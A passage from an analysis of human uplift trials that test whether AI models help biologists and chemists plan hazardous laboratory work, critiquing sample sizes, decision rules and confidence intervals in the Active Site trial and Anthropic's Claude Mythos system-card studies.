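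Their rule of thumb for sample size also gives samples that are too small for finding rare successes. They suggest putting about 1/p people in the AI arm, where p is the chance that a determined attacker would give up after a failure. If p is 1 percent, the arm has 100 people, which they say is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But 100 people give only a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95 percent chance requires about 300.

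Two of their design suggestions would make rare gains easier to find. One is to use a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that successes in the AI arm stand out. The other is to let everyone attempt each stage, even after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, people who failed task 2 could not try task 4, so the trial could not show whether AI would have helped them with it.

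### Judging the average plan or the best one

Some developers decide in advance what result would concern them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, describes two trials with very different decision rules.

In one trial, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a known laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve participants had Mythos Preview, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors.

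The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and did significantly better than the internet-only group. However, the best plan in each of these two model groups had two critical errors. No participant wrote a complete plan, and all but two made at least four critical errors.

These figures imply that at least half of the people with Mythos Preview made four or five critical errors. The model working alone did about the same, making three to five errors in each of five runs, with an average of 4.0. Participants may therefore have relied on the model for most of the plan and corrected little of it. If so, a better model could bring many users close to success at the same time, and the average would be a useful measure. But if only a few users can find and fix the model's remaining errors, the effect will appear only in the best plans.

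In the other trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a more open-ended and more dangerous project. Anthropic reported no control arm. This trial's rule required only one plan that graders judged both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard.

The next table shows how likely each rule is to detect different effects. It assumes that graders make no mistakes and that anyone who doesn't write a flawless plan makes 4.3 critical errors, except in the last row. It also assumes that a flawless plan would satisfy every part of the one-plan rule.

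| Effect of the AI | Chance of meeting the average rule, 12 people | Chance of meeting the one-plan rule, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users write a flawless plan | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 5% of users write a flawless plan | under 0.1% | 40% |
| 25% of users write a flawless plan | 1% | 94% |
| 50% of users write a flawless plan | 39% | over 99% |
| Every user makes exactly one critical error | 100% | 0% |

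Under the average rule, seven of the 12 participants would have to write flawless plans before the result counted as notable. A result could also meet the rule when nobody has a workable plan, as in the last row. The rule helps track general improvement across models but is almost useless for finding a small group of successful users. Amazon's requirement of an average gain of at least 10 percent of the scale has the same weakness.

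The one-plan rule is much better suited to detecting rare gains, but ten people are still too few, because it would miss gains that occur in only 5 percent of people more often than not. It is also more prone to false alarms. If graders had a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving any given plan, the chance of at least one false approval among ten plans would be 18 percent.

Without a control arm, the graders also have to judge what each participant could have done alone. Anthropic noted that experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios of this kind, so one participant with unexpected expertise could produce a strong plan with little help. The comparison with earlier models helps somewhat, but it can't replace a control group working without AI at the same time.

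### Newer trials with teams

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported several more human studies. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

One study used five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. Teams are a useful test of large gains because they can combine skills that few individuals have. But each team produced one plan, so there were only five results from 15 people, and all five plans had critical gaps.

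Another study compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic described the benefit as significant. If the outcome were pass/fail, Fisher's test would give p < 0.05 only if at least six of the seven succeeded with AI and none of the three succeeded without it. A graded score can provide more information, but with three controls, one unusually good or bad performance could change the comparison greatly.

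In an exercise on protecting a crop from disease, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to develop a strategy using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

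Anthropic suggested that access to the model had nullified the specialists' advantage. That could be right, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference and all rankings were equally likely, the top two teams would both be non-specialists 20 percent of the time. Even if specialists had a moderate advantage, this result would not be very surprising. Every team had the model, so the exercise also can't measure how much the model helped. The graders' estimate of 72.5 days is a judgment about time saved, not about whether the teams could have succeeded without the model.

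### How much the success counts rule out

Several of these trials published enough data to calculate exact intervals for the rate of full success. The intervals in the table assume that the participants or teams were drawn at random from a larger population, which is doubtful for volunteers and employees.

| Trial | Full success with AI | Exact 95% interval | Full success without AI | Exact 95% interval |
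|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, core sequence | 4 of 77 | 1.4 to 12.8% | 5 of 76 | 2.2 to 14.7% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, confirmed product | 3 of 5 | 15 to 95% | 2 of 5 | 5 to 85% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, known procedure | 0 of 12 | 0 to 26% | 0 of 6 | 0 to 46% |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, open-ended project | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | No control arm reported | – |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, teams | 0 of 5 teams | 0 to 52% | No control arm reported | – |

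The Los Alamos procedure was easy enough that controls often finished it. In the other trials, every interval for people or teams with AI includes a success rate of 5 percent, as with model B. The trials of the newer models were much smaller than the Active Site trial, so they are the least able to rule out a small group of users who succeed. They provide better evidence about what kinds of errors remain in the plans than about how many users might avoid them.

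### Covariates and subgroups

None of these trials appears to report covariate-adjusted quantile effects. Most had too few participants for adjustment to help at the top of the distribution, and several reported no numerical results for individuals.

The Active Site trial had the most data on its participants, but the researchers limited their subgroup analysis to task 2 because too few people completed the later tasks. They tested whether the effect of AI access varied with nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or previous use of language models, and found no significant differences (p = 0.90, 0.27 and 0.12).

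For nonverbal reasoning, the 95 percent interval for the ratio of odds ratios ran from 0.39 to 2.27, so the effect of AI on the odds of success could have been less than half as large, or more than twice as large, for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test. More than half of the people in each arm completed task 2, so the analysis also concerns the middle of the distribution and can't show who would benefit on tasks that only a few people complete.

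The same analysis suggests that adjusting for background would have added little precision. Across both arms, an increase of one standard deviation in biology experience multiplied the odds of completing task 2 by only 1.02, and the same increase in experience with language models multiplied them by 1.05. Nonverbal reasoning was a much stronger predictor, but only 127 of the 153 participants took that test, and they took it at the end of the study, so it can't serve as a baseline covariate.
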